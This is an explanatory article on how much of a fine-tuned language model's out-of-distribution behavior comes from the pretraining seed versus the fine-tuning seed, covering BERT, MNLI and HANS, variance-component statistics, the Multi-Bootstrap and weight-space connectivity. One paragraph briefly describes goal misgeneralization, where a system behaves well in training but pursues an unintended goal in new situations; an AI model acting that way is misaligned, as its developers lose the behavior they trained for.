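# How much of a fine-tuned model's out-of-distribution behavior comes from the pretraining seed and how much from the fine-tuning seed

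## The two random draws behind a fine-tuned model

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it on a very large body of text with a general task, such as guessing missing words. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples of the task they care about. Both stages depend on random numbers, so repeating either stage with different random numbers produces a different model. The resulting models may behave almost identically on test data that resemble the fine-tuning data, yet differ greatly on other kinds of data. Since 2020, researchers have tried to work out how much of this variation comes from each stage, mainly by running both stages many times and comparing the results.

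### Pretraining, fine-tuning and what each seed sets

Much of the evidence concerns BERT, a language model from Google. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pretrained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. A program picked 15% of the word pieces in each passage at random and hid most of them, and the network had to predict the originals from the words on either side. The network also had to predict whether one passage followed another in the source. Neither task needs human labels. After each batch of text, the program slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. BERT-Base, the smaller version, has 110 million weights. The finished set of weights is called a checkpoint.

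A BERT checkpoint can fill gaps in a sentence, but it can't label a pair of sentences, for example as "the first sentence implies the second". To make this possible, a developer adds an output layer, a small grid of new weights that turns the network's summary of its input into a score for each possible label. With three labels, BERT-Base needs 3 × 768 = 2,304 new weights. The developer then trains both the old and new weights on labelled examples.

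Pretraining takes far more compute than fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues report that the fine-tuning for any of their results takes an hour or less on a single Cloud TPU, Google's processor for machine learning. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021), which released 25 newly pretrained BERT checkpoints, reports that each one took about four and a half days on 16 TPU chips. Most people who work with BERT therefore download a published checkpoint instead of pretraining their own, so they see many fine-tuning draws but only one pretraining draw.

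A computer generates random numbers from a starting number, called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The pretraining seed determines the model's initial weights and the order of the training text. BERT's initial weights are drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02.

The fine-tuning seed determines less than the pretraining seed: the order of the labelled examples and, where there is a new output layer, that layer's initial weights. When fine-tuning proved unstable on small datasets, Devlin and colleagues restarted it from the same checkpoint with reshuffled data and a newly initialized output layer. A single seed commonly sets both the data order and the initial weights. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) used a separate seed for each so that they could vary one while holding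 the other fixed. The new layer held only 2,048 of the 340 million weights (0.0006%) in the larger BERT that they used, but its starting values can affect the direction in which all the other weights move, because every early adjustment to the rest of the network passes through it.

A model that generates text needs no new layer because it can give its answer as text, and fine-tuning it is just more training on examples of a new task. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) uses such a model, and its fine-tuning seed controls only the order of the data. The fine-tuning seed controls slightly more in the BERT experiments, which matters when comparing the numbers.

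### Testing on familiar and unfamiliar data

An in-distribution test uses new examples from the same source as the training examples, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) make this distinction in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, which serves as the running example here. They fine-tuned BERT on a dataset called MNLI, then tested it on held-out MNLI examples and on a second dataset called HANS.

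*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MNLI, a collection of 433,000 sentence pairs. Crowdworkers read sentences, called premises, from ten genres of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations and fiction. For each premise, a worker wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one that cannot be true (contradiction). For example, "Finally she turned back to him" entails "She turned to him", and "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me". The model gets a pair and has to output the label.

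Five of MNLI's ten genres appear only in the development and test sets, so some of its evaluation material is unfamiliar to the model. But workers from the same pool wrote those pairs too, with only slightly different instructions, so any habits they had in writing hypotheses will also appear there. Out-of-distribution is a matter of degree, and HANS differs considerably more from the training data.

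McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built HANS to catch a particular shortcut: answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Often this works. "The banker near the judge saw the actor" does entail "The banker saw the actor". It fails on the following item:

- Premise: The doctors visited the lawyer.
- Hypothesis: The lawyer visited the doctors.

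The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a model that relies on word overlap will label the pair as entailment because all the words match.

HANS contains 30,000 such pairs, generated from 30 templates. Some target narrower versions of the shortcut, such as assuming that a premise entails any complete clause inside it, though "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept". The shortcut gives the right answer in half the templates and the wrong one in the other half, so a model that always follows it scores 50%, the same as chance. The informative score is the one on the half where the shortcut fails. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and testers count a model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers as non-entailment.

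A second OOD test, Winogender, comes from *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018). It has 720 sentences built from 120 templates about 60 occupations. In one, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late". The system has to link the pronoun to the right person. Changing "she" to "he" never changes the correct answer, so a system whose links change with the pronoun is relying on gender.

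### What the training data leave open

A model can do well on MNLI with or without the overlap shortcut, because the shortcut fails on so few MNLI pairs. When McCoy and colleagues built HANS, they searched the 392,702 pairs in the MNLI training set and found 2,158 where the shortcut gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. At the same rate, the shortcut would fail on about seven pairs in a held-out set of 10,000. A model that got all seven wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

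Even the 261 training pairs are weaker evidence against the shortcut than they look, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could get those right by adding a second crude rule, that a missing negation means contradiction, and keeping the first rule for everything else. The second rule doesn't cover the other 128 pairs.

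A toy model shows how chance comes in. Suppose a program scores each pair as *u*·*a* + *v*·*b*, where *a* is 1 if all the words overlap and 0 if they do not, *b* is 1 if the premise really entails the hypothesis and 0 if it does not, and *u* and *v* are the weights that training adjusts. The target score is *b*. Suppose also that in the training data *a* and *b* always agree. Then each training example pushes *u* and *v* by exactly the same amount, because from the point of view of the error the two are interchangeable. Their sum moves toward 1, at which point the program makes no training errors. Their difference, *d* = *u* − *v*, never moves from its starting value. So training ends with

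*u* = (1 + *d*)/2 and *v* = (1 − *d*)/2.

An item like the one about the doctors and the lawyer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its score is *u*. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5. If the weights started with a difference of 0.4, the score is 0.7 and the program outputs "entailment". If they started with a difference of −0.6, the score is 0.2 and it outputs "non-entailment". Both programs are perfect on the training data and on any test that resembles it.

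BERT is far more complicated than the toy model. In a network with many layers, the order of the examples matters as well as the starting point, because the effect of each adjustment depends on the weights at that moment. MNLI also contains a few exceptions. In the toy model, exceptions would eventually push *u* down toward zero from any starting point, but MNLI has few of them and fine-tuning is short (three passes through the data in the running example). Still, when the training data do not determine which of two rules a model learns, the starting weights and the order of the data may.

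*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified when it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution, and nothing in the process selects for the ones that will also do well on other data. The paper distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, where a model scores better on the training data by learning the wrong rule. Its example is a system for diagnosing skin lesions from photographs in which doctors had already inked marks around the suspicious ones. The marks carry real information about the diagnosis, so any model that makes the best use of such photographs will use them, and retraining with a new seed will not help. With underspecification, models that are trained identically except for the seed behave differently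 on other data, and some of them may do well.

AI safety researchers worry about a related problem called goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves well throughout training but then competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend when it meets a new situation. If several goals would all have produced the same good behavior in training, training alone does not single out the intended one. The overlap shortcut has the same structure on a small scale, although a sentence classifier has no real goals.

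### Artifact and procedure

This makes it risky to generalize about what "BERT" does. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, which is one particular trained model, from the procedure, which consists of the architecture, the training data, the method for drawing initial weights and the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces). One procedure can produce any number of artifacts, so an experiment on a single published checkpoint primarily tests that artifact.

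Because training has two stages, a claim about a fine-tuned model can be read in three ways. For example, the claim that BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, relies on word overlap might be about one fine-tuned model. In that case, evaluating the model once on HANS is enough to check it. If the claim is about the models produced by fine-tuning the published checkpoint on MNLI, checking it requires fine-tuning that checkpoint repeatedly with new seeds. If it is about the BERT recipe as a whole, checking it also requires repeating pretraining with new seeds, because all models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share the same pretraining draw. Most people who make such a claim probably mean the third reading, which takes by far the most compute to test.

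Suppose two teams each pretrain a BERT with the same recipe but different seeds, then fine-tune their own checkpoints on MNLI. The two models get similar scores on MNLI but behave differently on HANS. Was that difference already present in the base models?

In the toy model, *d* would already be set in the checkpoint, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and would leave *d* unchanged. We can't assume this for BERT, because the new output layer and the order of the examples add randomness. The teams also can't check by running HANS on the pretrained checkpoints, which have no output layer for the task. Comparing how well the checkpoints predict missing words may not reveal a difference between them.

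The teams can fine-tune their checkpoints again with new seeds. If the first team's models keep failing on HANS while the second team's keep passing, the difference came from the checkpoints. If each team's models vary as much as the two teams' models combined, it came from fine-tuning. Both may well contribute, so the studies divide the total variance of the scores into components, one for each seed. The split may also differ between checkpoints, with some almost determining how the fine-tuned model behaves and others leaving it to the fine-tuning seed.

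## How the variance is split, and how well it can be estimated

To divide the variance between the two seeds, researchers use a nested grid, in which each of several checkpoints has its own set of fine-tuning runs. Geneticists have long used the same arithmetic to measure how strongly siblings resemble each other, with families in place of checkpoints and children in place of fine-tuned models.

### The nested model

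The model writes each score as a sum:

score = μ + *p* + *t*

Here μ is the average score over endless repetitions of both pretraining and fine-tuning. The pretraining effect, *p*, is one checkpoint's average score over endless fine-tuning runs, minus μ. All models fine-tuned from that checkpoint therefore have the same *p*. The fine-tuning effect, *t*, is one fine-tuned model's score minus its checkpoint's average.

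These are definitions, so they hold however training works. Since *t* is a deviation from the checkpoint's own average, it averages zero within every checkpoint. It therefore can't be correlated with *p*, and the variances of the two effects add up. Statisticians call this the law of total variance:

variance of all scores = variance of the checkpoints' averages + average variance within a checkpoint

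The two terms on the right are the variance components for pretraining, *P*, and fine-tuning, *T*. The pretraining share is *P*/(*P* + *T*). This share is also the correlation between the scores of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint, which is why statisticians call it the intraclass correlation. It ranges from 0, where one model's score doesn't help predict the score of another model from its checkpoint, to 1, where all models from a checkpoint score the same.

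### Estimating the share from a grid

Nobody can observe a long-run average, so *P* and *T* have to come from a finite grid of *k* checkpoints with *n* fine-tuning runs each. Here is an invented grid of OOD accuracies with *k* = 3 and *n* = 3:

| Checkpoint | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

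Within checkpoint A, the runs differ from their mean by −0.04, 0 and 0.04. The squares of these differences add up to 0.0032, and dividing by *n* − 1 = 2 gives a variance of 0.0016. B and C happen to have the same variance, so the average across checkpoints, called the within-checkpoint mean square (MSW), which estimates *T*, is also 0.0016.

The variance of the three checkpoint means is 0.0101. It's tempting to take this as the estimate of *P*, but it is too large on average. Each mean comes from only three runs, so the means would differ a little even if all checkpoints were equally good. An average of *n* independent runs has a variance of *T*/*n* around its long-run value, so the variance of the means estimates *P* + *T*/*n*. Multiplying it by *n* gives the between-checkpoint mean square (MSB), which is 0.0304 in this grid and estimates *nP* + *T*. Subtracting MSW and dividing by *n*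 leaves an estimate of *P* alone:

*P* ≈ (MSB − MSW)/*n* = (0.0304 − 0.0016)/3 = 0.0096

The pretraining share is then 0.0096/(0.0096 + 0.0016), or 86%.

Papers often print only the ratio MSB/MSW, known as the *F* statistic. Here *F* = 0.0304/0.0016 = 19. Dividing the top and bottom of the share by MSW gives a formula that needs nothing except *F* and *n*:

pretraining share = (*F* − 1)/(*F* − 1 + *n*) = 18/21 = 86%

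Readers can use this formula to check what a published percentage refers to. For example, Yang and Park report *F* = 125 for seven checkpoints with fourteen fine-tuning runs each. The formula gives 124/138, or 89.9%, which is the share they attribute to the pretraining seed.

If pretraining had no effect, *F* would be close to 1 and the estimated share close to zero. An *F* below 1 gives a negative estimate, which happens when the checkpoint means are by chance closer together than fine-tuning noise would usually make them. Researchers usually report negative estimates as zero.

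The subtraction only lowers the estimate of *P* from 0.0101 to 0.0096 in the invented grid, but it matters a lot when the pretraining effect is small. If pretraining has no effect and each checkpoint has five fine-tuning runs, the variance of the checkpoint means will be around *T*/5, and treating it as *P* would give a pretraining share of about one sixth. With a single run per checkpoint, the variance of the scores contains all of *T*, and no subtraction can remove it because MSW cannot be calculated. Sellam and colleagues allow for the same problem less formally by comparing the spread of their checkpoint means with the spread of means from randomly assembled groups of five runs. On their Winogender measure, the spread for the random groups was less than half as large.

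Variances are in squared units, so 86% of the variance is not 86% of the typical difference. In the invented grid, the standard deviation is 0.098 for the pretraining effect and 0.040 for the fine-tuning effect, a ratio of about 2.4 to 1. Two models from the same checkpoint would differ by 0.057 (root mean square), and two from different checkpoints by 0.15. The share also does not measure the total variance. If every gap in the grid were a hundred times smaller, the share would still be 86%, but no user would notice which checkpoint they had. A study should therefore report *P* and *T* as well as the share.

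### Checkpoints that differ in sensitivity

*T* is an average over checkpoints, and the law of total variance allows the effect of the fine-tuning seed to differ between them. Suppose the invented grid is changed so that all three runs from A score 0.54, all three from B score 0.34, and the runs from C score 0.39, 0.46 and 0.53. The checkpoint means are the same as before, *F* is 18.6 and the share is 85%. But the 85% doesn't describe any single checkpoint, because the fine-tuning seed now makes no difference for A or B and accounts for all the variation among runs from C.

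Scores with a floor or ceiling make this more likely. If all the models from a checkpoint score near chance, they have little room to differ, while models from a checkpoint in the middle of the scale have more. Among Yang and Park's seven checkpoints, the gap between the best and worst of fourteen runs was 0.03 for one and 0.21 for another. A plot of every run, grouped by checkpoint, makes such differences easy to see. For someone who already has a particular checkpoint, the variance within that checkpoint is a better guide than the pooled *T*.

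### Nested and crossed designs

In a nested grid, run 1 of checkpoint A is unrelated to run 1 of checkpoint B. A crossed design instead reuses the same *n* fine-tuning seeds on every checkpoint, so each column of the table corresponds to one order of the fine-tuning data. The design splits the fine-tuning effect into an effect of data order that is the same for all checkpoints and an interaction specific to each combination of checkpoint and order.

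Suppose the columns of the original grid are three such orders. Order 3 then beats order 1 by 0.08 on every checkpoint, and there is no interaction. Now rearrange the same scores within the rows:

| Checkpoint | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.42 |

Every column now averages 0.447, so no order is better overall. Order 3 is best for A, order 1 for B and order 2 for C, and the fine-tuning effect is entirely interaction. Because a nested analysis ignores the columns, it gives *F* = 19 and a share of 86% for both tables.

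If some data orders are better for all checkpoints, a developer can find a good one once and reuse it, but if the effect is all interaction, the developer has to search again for each new checkpoint. Interaction depends on both seeds, but the nested model counts it as fine-tuning variance by convention. The pretraining share therefore includes only the checkpoint effects that remain after averaging over fine-tuning seeds, and it can be low even when the checkpoint matters a good deal in combination with particular fine-tuning seeds.

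There is some reason to expect the two seeds to interact when the fine-tuning seed also sets the initial weights of a new output layer. Those weights multiply the 768 numbers in BERT-Base's summary of its input, and the number in a given position may mean something unrelated in another checkpoint. There is therefore no obvious reason for initial weights that suit one checkpoint to suit another. Data order could more plausibly have a similar effect across checkpoints, for example if it puts the rare exceptions to a shortcut near the end of training.

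The nested formula makes the estimate of *P* slightly too small for crossed data. All the checkpoints in a crossed grid share the same orders, so any general effect of order cancels out of comparisons between checkpoint means, but the formula subtracts it anyway. If the original grid is treated as crossed, the right estimate is the raw 0.0101.

A crossed grid with one run per cell also can't separate interaction from the noise between repeated runs with both seeds unchanged. This noise can be large. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, replicated Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing a single bit of a network's starting weights makes its predictions diverge as much as a new seed does, but found that this depends on the length of training. If ordinary hardware introduces rounding differences of that size, a given data order may not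 have a repeatable effect at all. Separating interaction from this noise takes at least two runs in some cells. Yang and Park, who crossed initial weights with data orders within pretraining, had one run per cell.

### Precision depends on the number of checkpoints

The invented grid has nine scores, but only three of its draws bear on *P*. If the checkpoint means follow a normal distribution, then (*k* − 1) times their observed variance, divided by the true variance, follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives a 95% confidence interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate:

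| Checkpoints | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 | 39.5 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.35 |

With five checkpoints, the true variance could be anywhere from a third of the estimate to eight times the estimate. With 25, the variance is still uncertain by about a factor of two in either direction, which means the true standard deviation could be 0.78 to 1.39 times its estimate. With three, there is practically no upper limit on *P*. For the invented grid, the calculated limit is 0.40, but the variance of accuracies between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25.

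More fine-tuning runs per checkpoint give a better estimate of *T*, the fine-tuning-seed variance, and shrink the *T*/*n* it adds to the variance of the checkpoint means. But however many runs there are, the standard error of the estimated pretraining-seed variance is still about √(2/(*k* − 1)) times the true variance, where *k* is the number of checkpoints. That is 71% with five checkpoints and 29% with 25. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many checkpoints.

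Under the same assumptions, the *F* distribution gives an interval for the share. For the invented grid, the estimate is 86% and the interval runs from 35% to over 99%. With unlimited fine-tuning runs on the same three checkpoints and the same estimates of *P* and *T*, the lower end would rise to about 62%, but the upper end would not change. A grid of 25 checkpoints with five runs each and the same estimated share would give an interval from about 77% to 92%.

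Pretraining a new checkpoint takes more compute than fine-tuning an existing one, so researchers with a fixed compute budget may be tempted to fine-tune a few checkpoints many times, which leaves too few checkpoints to estimate *P* well.

The intervals in the table may also be too narrow, because they assume normality. Suppose that one checkpoint in twenty generalizes far better than the rest, roughly the proportion of good ones in Yang and Park's study. A random sample of five would contain none of these checkpoints about 77% of the time, and a sample of 25 would contain none about 28% of the time. An estimate from a sample without any would be too low, and the researchers couldn't tell that from the data.

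Researchers also inflate *P* if they pick some very good and some very bad checkpoints to make a clear figure, because the statistical model treats the checkpoints as random draws from the procedure. Yang and Park got a share of 90% from checkpoints they picked to span the range, and 74% from a random sample.

### Noise from a finite test set

The scores in a real grid also depend on which examples happen to be in the test set. Two equally accurate models will usually get slightly different scores because they miss different examples. Jordan distinguishes the variance of scores on a particular test set from the variance on the underlying distribution, meaning the variance in the accuracy that models would have on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. The test-set variance is larger on average. For a test set of *m* independently drawn examples, Jordan proves that its expected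 value is

(1 − 1/*m*) × variance on the distribution + (1/*m*) × average variance on a single example

If a fraction *q* of training runs get an example wrong, the variance on that example is *q*(1 − *q*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the runs split evenly. Rearranging gives an unbiased estimate of the variance on the distribution:

*m*/(*m* − 1) × [observed variance of scores − (sum of *q*(1 − *q*) over the test examples)/*m*²]

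The subtracted term is the variance the scores would have if each error were an independent coin flip, biased by that example's *q*. The remaining variance comes from runs that do better or worse on many examples at once.

The correction can remove nearly all of the measured variance between runs. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The standard deviation of test-set accuracy between runs was 0.15 percentage points before the correction and 0.033 after it. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of the runs on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, which suggests that the best seed on a test set like this one is mostly the best by chance.

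Jordan also fine-tuned BERT-Base and BERT-Large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a two-label dataset with 1,725 test examples. Correcting for test-set noise reduced BERT-Base's standard deviation from 0.80 points to 0.21, so about 93% of its apparent variance was noise. BERT-Large's standard deviation fell only from 2.24 points to 2.08. It was therefore about 10 times BERT-Base's after the correction, compared with 2.8 times before.

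For OOD tests, Jordan's results give more reason to think the spread is real. In 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the corrected standard deviation was 0.034 points on the ordinary validation set but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, one of the distribution-shifted sets. All three shifted sets had far more genuine variance than the unshifted ones, and Jordan says the reason is unknown. One possible reason, suggested by the toy model of the overlap shortcut, is that a model that follows the shortcut fails on many items together, so its errors are far from independent.

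In a nested grid, test-set noise can inflate both components. Some of the noise differs between runs from the same checkpoint, which inflates *T*. Models from the same checkpoint also tend to miss the same examples, and this noise does not average out over fine-tuning runs, so it inflates *P*. The share can therefore be too high or too low. Jordan's proof holds however errors are measured, so the same correction works for each component. To correct *P*, one calculates it separately for each test example, adds up these values, divides by *m*², and subtracts the result from the raw *P*. The correction for *T* is the same.

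Whether it's worth doing depends on the size of the test set. Independent errors on *m* test items add a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√*m*, which is 0.4 percentage points for the 15,000 HANS items on which the shortcut fails and 1.9 points for the 720 Winogender sentences.

The HANS figure is probably too optimistic because the 15,000 items come from only 15 templates and are not independent. It applies to claims about new sentences from the same templates. For claims about new kinds of sentence, the templates are the examples, so *m* is 15 and the limit rises to 13 points. Sellam and colleagues faced the same choice when measuring gender bias on Winogender, and treated the 60 occupations as the units rather than the 720 sentences.

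### The Multi-Bootstrap

Many experiments with several checkpoints have a simpler aim than a variance share. The researchers want to know the average score of a procedure, or whether a change to the procedure improves it. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap for this. It is a version of the bootstrap, a general method that estimates the error in a result by recalculating it on random resamples of the data. It goes as follows:

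1. Draw *k* checkpoints from the *k* in the grid, with replacement, so that some may appear several times and others not at all.
2. Separately draw *m* test examples from the *m* in the test set, again with replacement.
3. Score each drawn checkpoint on the drawn examples, averaging over all its fine-tuning runs, and then average over the drawn checkpoints.
4. Repeat these steps many times (Sellam and colleagues use 1,000) and record each result.

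In the invented grid, leaving out the test examples, one draw might be A, A and C, which average 0.513, and the next B, C and C, which average 0.42. The spread of these averages around the grid's actual mean of 0.447 approximates the error in that mean.

The procedure resamples checkpoints but not fine-tuning runs. The observed checkpoint means have variance *P* + *T*/*n*, which already includes the fine-tuning noise, so resampling the runs too would count that noise twice. The method also works with one fine-tuning run per checkpoint, although such data can't be used to estimate either seed's share of the variance.

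Sellam and colleagues prove that the approximation is good when the numbers of checkpoints and test examples are both large. With few checkpoints it understates the uncertainty, because resampling *k* checkpoints multiplies their contribution to the standard error by √((*k* − 1)/*k*). That contribution is about 11% too small with five checkpoints and 2% too small with 25.

To compare two procedures, the researchers subtract one average from the other in every resample. The comparison is paired if they made the second set of models by modifying the checkpoints in the first, for example with extra pretraining. Each resample then uses the same checkpoints and examples for both sets. A checkpoint that scores unusually high before the change will often do so afterwards, so the subtraction cancels much of the variation between checkpoints and can reveal an improvement smaller than that variation.

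If the two procedures have separate checkpoints, the comparison is unpaired. Researchers then draw checkpoints independently for each procedure but use the same test examples for both. The interval is usually wider than in a paired comparison. If one procedure has only one model, such as the original BERT, they can calculate an interval for the other procedure and see where the single model's score falls, but they can't estimate how much the single model's own procedure varies.

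Resampling both checkpoints and examples can lead to a different conclusion than resampling checkpoints alone. Sellam and colleagues tested whether one method of reducing gender bias in BERT worked better than another. When they resampled only checkpoints, the *p*-value (the fraction of resamples in which the difference had the wrong sign) was 0.005. That suggests a clear improvement, but it does not account for the small number of occupations in the examples. The *p*-value was 0.053 when they resampled only examples and 0.132 when they resampled both.

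The Multi-Bootstrap gives the uncertainty about a mean, not a variance share. With enough checkpoints and test examples, its interval would shrink to almost nothing, but *P* and *T* would not change. A narrow interval around the average OOD accuracy is therefore not evidence that the procedure's next checkpoint will be close to that average.

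## Studies that vary only one of the two seeds

A nested grid takes a lot of compute, so many researchers who studied random seeds repeated only pretraining or only fine-tuning. These experiments can measure part of the variance, but which part depends on what the researchers repeated and when they tested the models:

| What the researchers repeat | What the variance of the scores estimates |
|---|---|
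| Fine-tuning, always from the same checkpoint | Fine-tuning variance for that checkpoint |
| Pretraining, with tests on the checkpoints themselves | Variance between base models before fine-tuning |
| Pretraining, with one fine-tuning run per checkpoint | *P* + *T* |

No row gives the pretraining share, which needs separate estimates of *P* and *T*.

### One hundred fine-tunings of one BERT

Researchers already knew that small networks trained from scratch on artificial tasks could generalize very differently from one another. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Weber and colleagues in which 50 networks all scored above 99% on familiar data, but in the most variable case their OOD accuracy ranged from close to zero to over 90%. The 100 BERT models showed that this can also happen with a pretrained model and an ordinary dataset.

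All 100 models started from the published BERT-Base checkpoint. Only the initial weights of the output layer and the order of the MNLI examples differed between runs. On the MNLI development set, every model scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models agreed on 93.1% of the examples. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. Some of the 526 probably have the wrong label. In one, the hypothesis attributes a figure to a report that the premise never mentions, but the dataset labels it as entailed.

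The real differences in MNLI accuracy may be even smaller than this range suggests. If one model gets an example right and another gets it wrong, their labels must differ, and labels differ on only 6.9% of examples. The average of *q*(1 − *q*), the variance on a single example, is therefore at most half of that, or 0.0345. Dividing by the number of examples, 9,815, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of at most 0.19 percentage points from test-set noise. The best and worst of 100 normally distributed scores are usually about five standard deviations apart, so noise alone could produce a range of up to 0.9 points, compared with the observed range of 1.2.

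On HANS, the models differed most on items where all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, but not as one continuous stretch, and the premise does not entail the hypothesis. HANS has five kinds of these:

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% | 17 |
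| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% | 18 |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% | 14 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% | 15 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% | 1 |

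Each construction has 1,000 items, so independent errors would add a standard deviation of at most 1.6 points. Averaged over all five constructions, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points. Two models fine-tuned from this checkpoint therefore differ by about 17 points (root mean square), although their MNLI scores are nearly the same.

The spread was much smaller on the narrower shortcuts. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 14% on items where a model could go wrong by accepting any continuous stretch of the premise, and from 3% to 24% on items where it could go wrong by accepting any complete clause. Accuracy was low on both types of item, which left less room for it to vary with the seed.

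The 100 runs give a fairly precise estimate of the fine-tuning variance for this checkpoint. If the scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the 12-point standard deviation runs from about 10.5 to 14 points. But we can't tell from this experiment whether the 28% average, or the failure of all 100 models on passives, is due to MNLI, the BERT recipe or the particular pretraining run behind the published checkpoint. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that models would vary even more if pretraining were also repeated, but they couldn't test this with only one checkpoint.

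### Splitting the fine-tuning seed

Dodge and colleagues separately varied the two parts of the fine-tuning seed, initial weights and data order, when fine-tuning the larger BERT on four datasets. They combined 25 sets of initial weights with 25 data orders on each of three small datasets: MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same), RTE (whether one sentence entails another) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). On SST, a larger dataset of movie-review sentences labelled positive or negative, they combined 15 of each, bringing the total to 2,100 runs across the four datasets.

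They then calculated how much the scores still varied when they held one of the two fixed. The figures are standard deviations on each dataset's own scale, on which 1 is a perfect score:

| Dataset | All runs | Same initial weights | Same data order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 0.061 | 0.058 | 0.059 |
| RTE | 0.069 | 0.066 | 0.067 |
| CoLA | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.095 |
| SST | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 0.0024 |

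Dodge and colleagues conclude that initial weights and data order contribute about equally, but their table suggests that neither contributes much by itself. On MRPC, fixing the initial weights reduces the variance by only about 10%, and fixing the data order by about 6%. The rest must come from particular combinations of weights and order, or from noise that would appear even if both stayed the same. With one run per combination, the experiment can't separate these. Data order matters more on SST, where fixing it removes about a quarter of the variance. Dodge and colleagues suggest this is because SST is a larger dataset, so it has more examples to order and its longer training moves the weights further from their starting values.

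There is some evidence that certain seeds are better in general, but it is weaker than it looks. Dodge and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the best and worst seeds on every dataset, but they picked those seeds after seeing the scores. Even if all 25 seeds were equally good, the best and worst would typically differ by enough to give a *p*-value of around 0.01. Only three of the eight comparisons have *p*-values far below that: initial weights on MRPC and RTE, and data order on SST. One set of initial weights also did well across datasets, coming first on CoLA and RTE, second on MRPC and third on SST. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, but all these runs started from the same checkpoint, so the same weights might not do well with another one.

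These numbers don't carry over to OOD behavior. All the scores are on validation data from the same source as the training data, and the validation sets are small (277 examples for RTE). On the three small datasets, some runs failed to learn the task and scored about as well as always guessing the most common label, so the standard deviations there partly measure how often fine-tuning fails. In the HANS experiment, by contrast, all 100 models had learned MNLI equally well.

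### Separate regions of weight space

McCoy and colleagues suggested that training can end at many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, and that the seed determines which one a run reaches. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for these end points by mixing the weights of pairs of models. Their MNLI models were the ones McCoy and colleagues had released, so the results help explain the spread in the earlier results but don't independently confirm it.

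Mixing two models with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ gives a model with weights *αw*₁ + (1 − *α*)*w*₂. As *α* goes from 0 to 1, the mixtures trace a straight line from the second model to the first. If the loss on MNLI stays low along the whole line, the two models lie in the same basin, a low region of the loss surface. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models with the best scores on the word-overlap items in HANS and the five with the worst. Mixtures of two good models or two bad models had a low loss on ordinary MNLI examples, but mixtures of a good and a bad model usually had a higher loss than either model alone. This rise in loss, or barrier, is therefore visible without OOD data.

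To sort all the models into groups, they defined a distance called the convexity gap. A barrier's height is the largest amount by which the loss on a line exceeds a straight-line interpolation between the losses at its two ends. The convexity gap is the height of the largest barrier on any segment of the line between two models, so it also includes a bump in the middle of an otherwise low stretch. This distance gave two clusters, and a model's position relative to them predicted its score on the word-overlap items much better than sharpness did. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises around a model's minimum, and earlier researchers had often proposed it as a sign of poor generalization.

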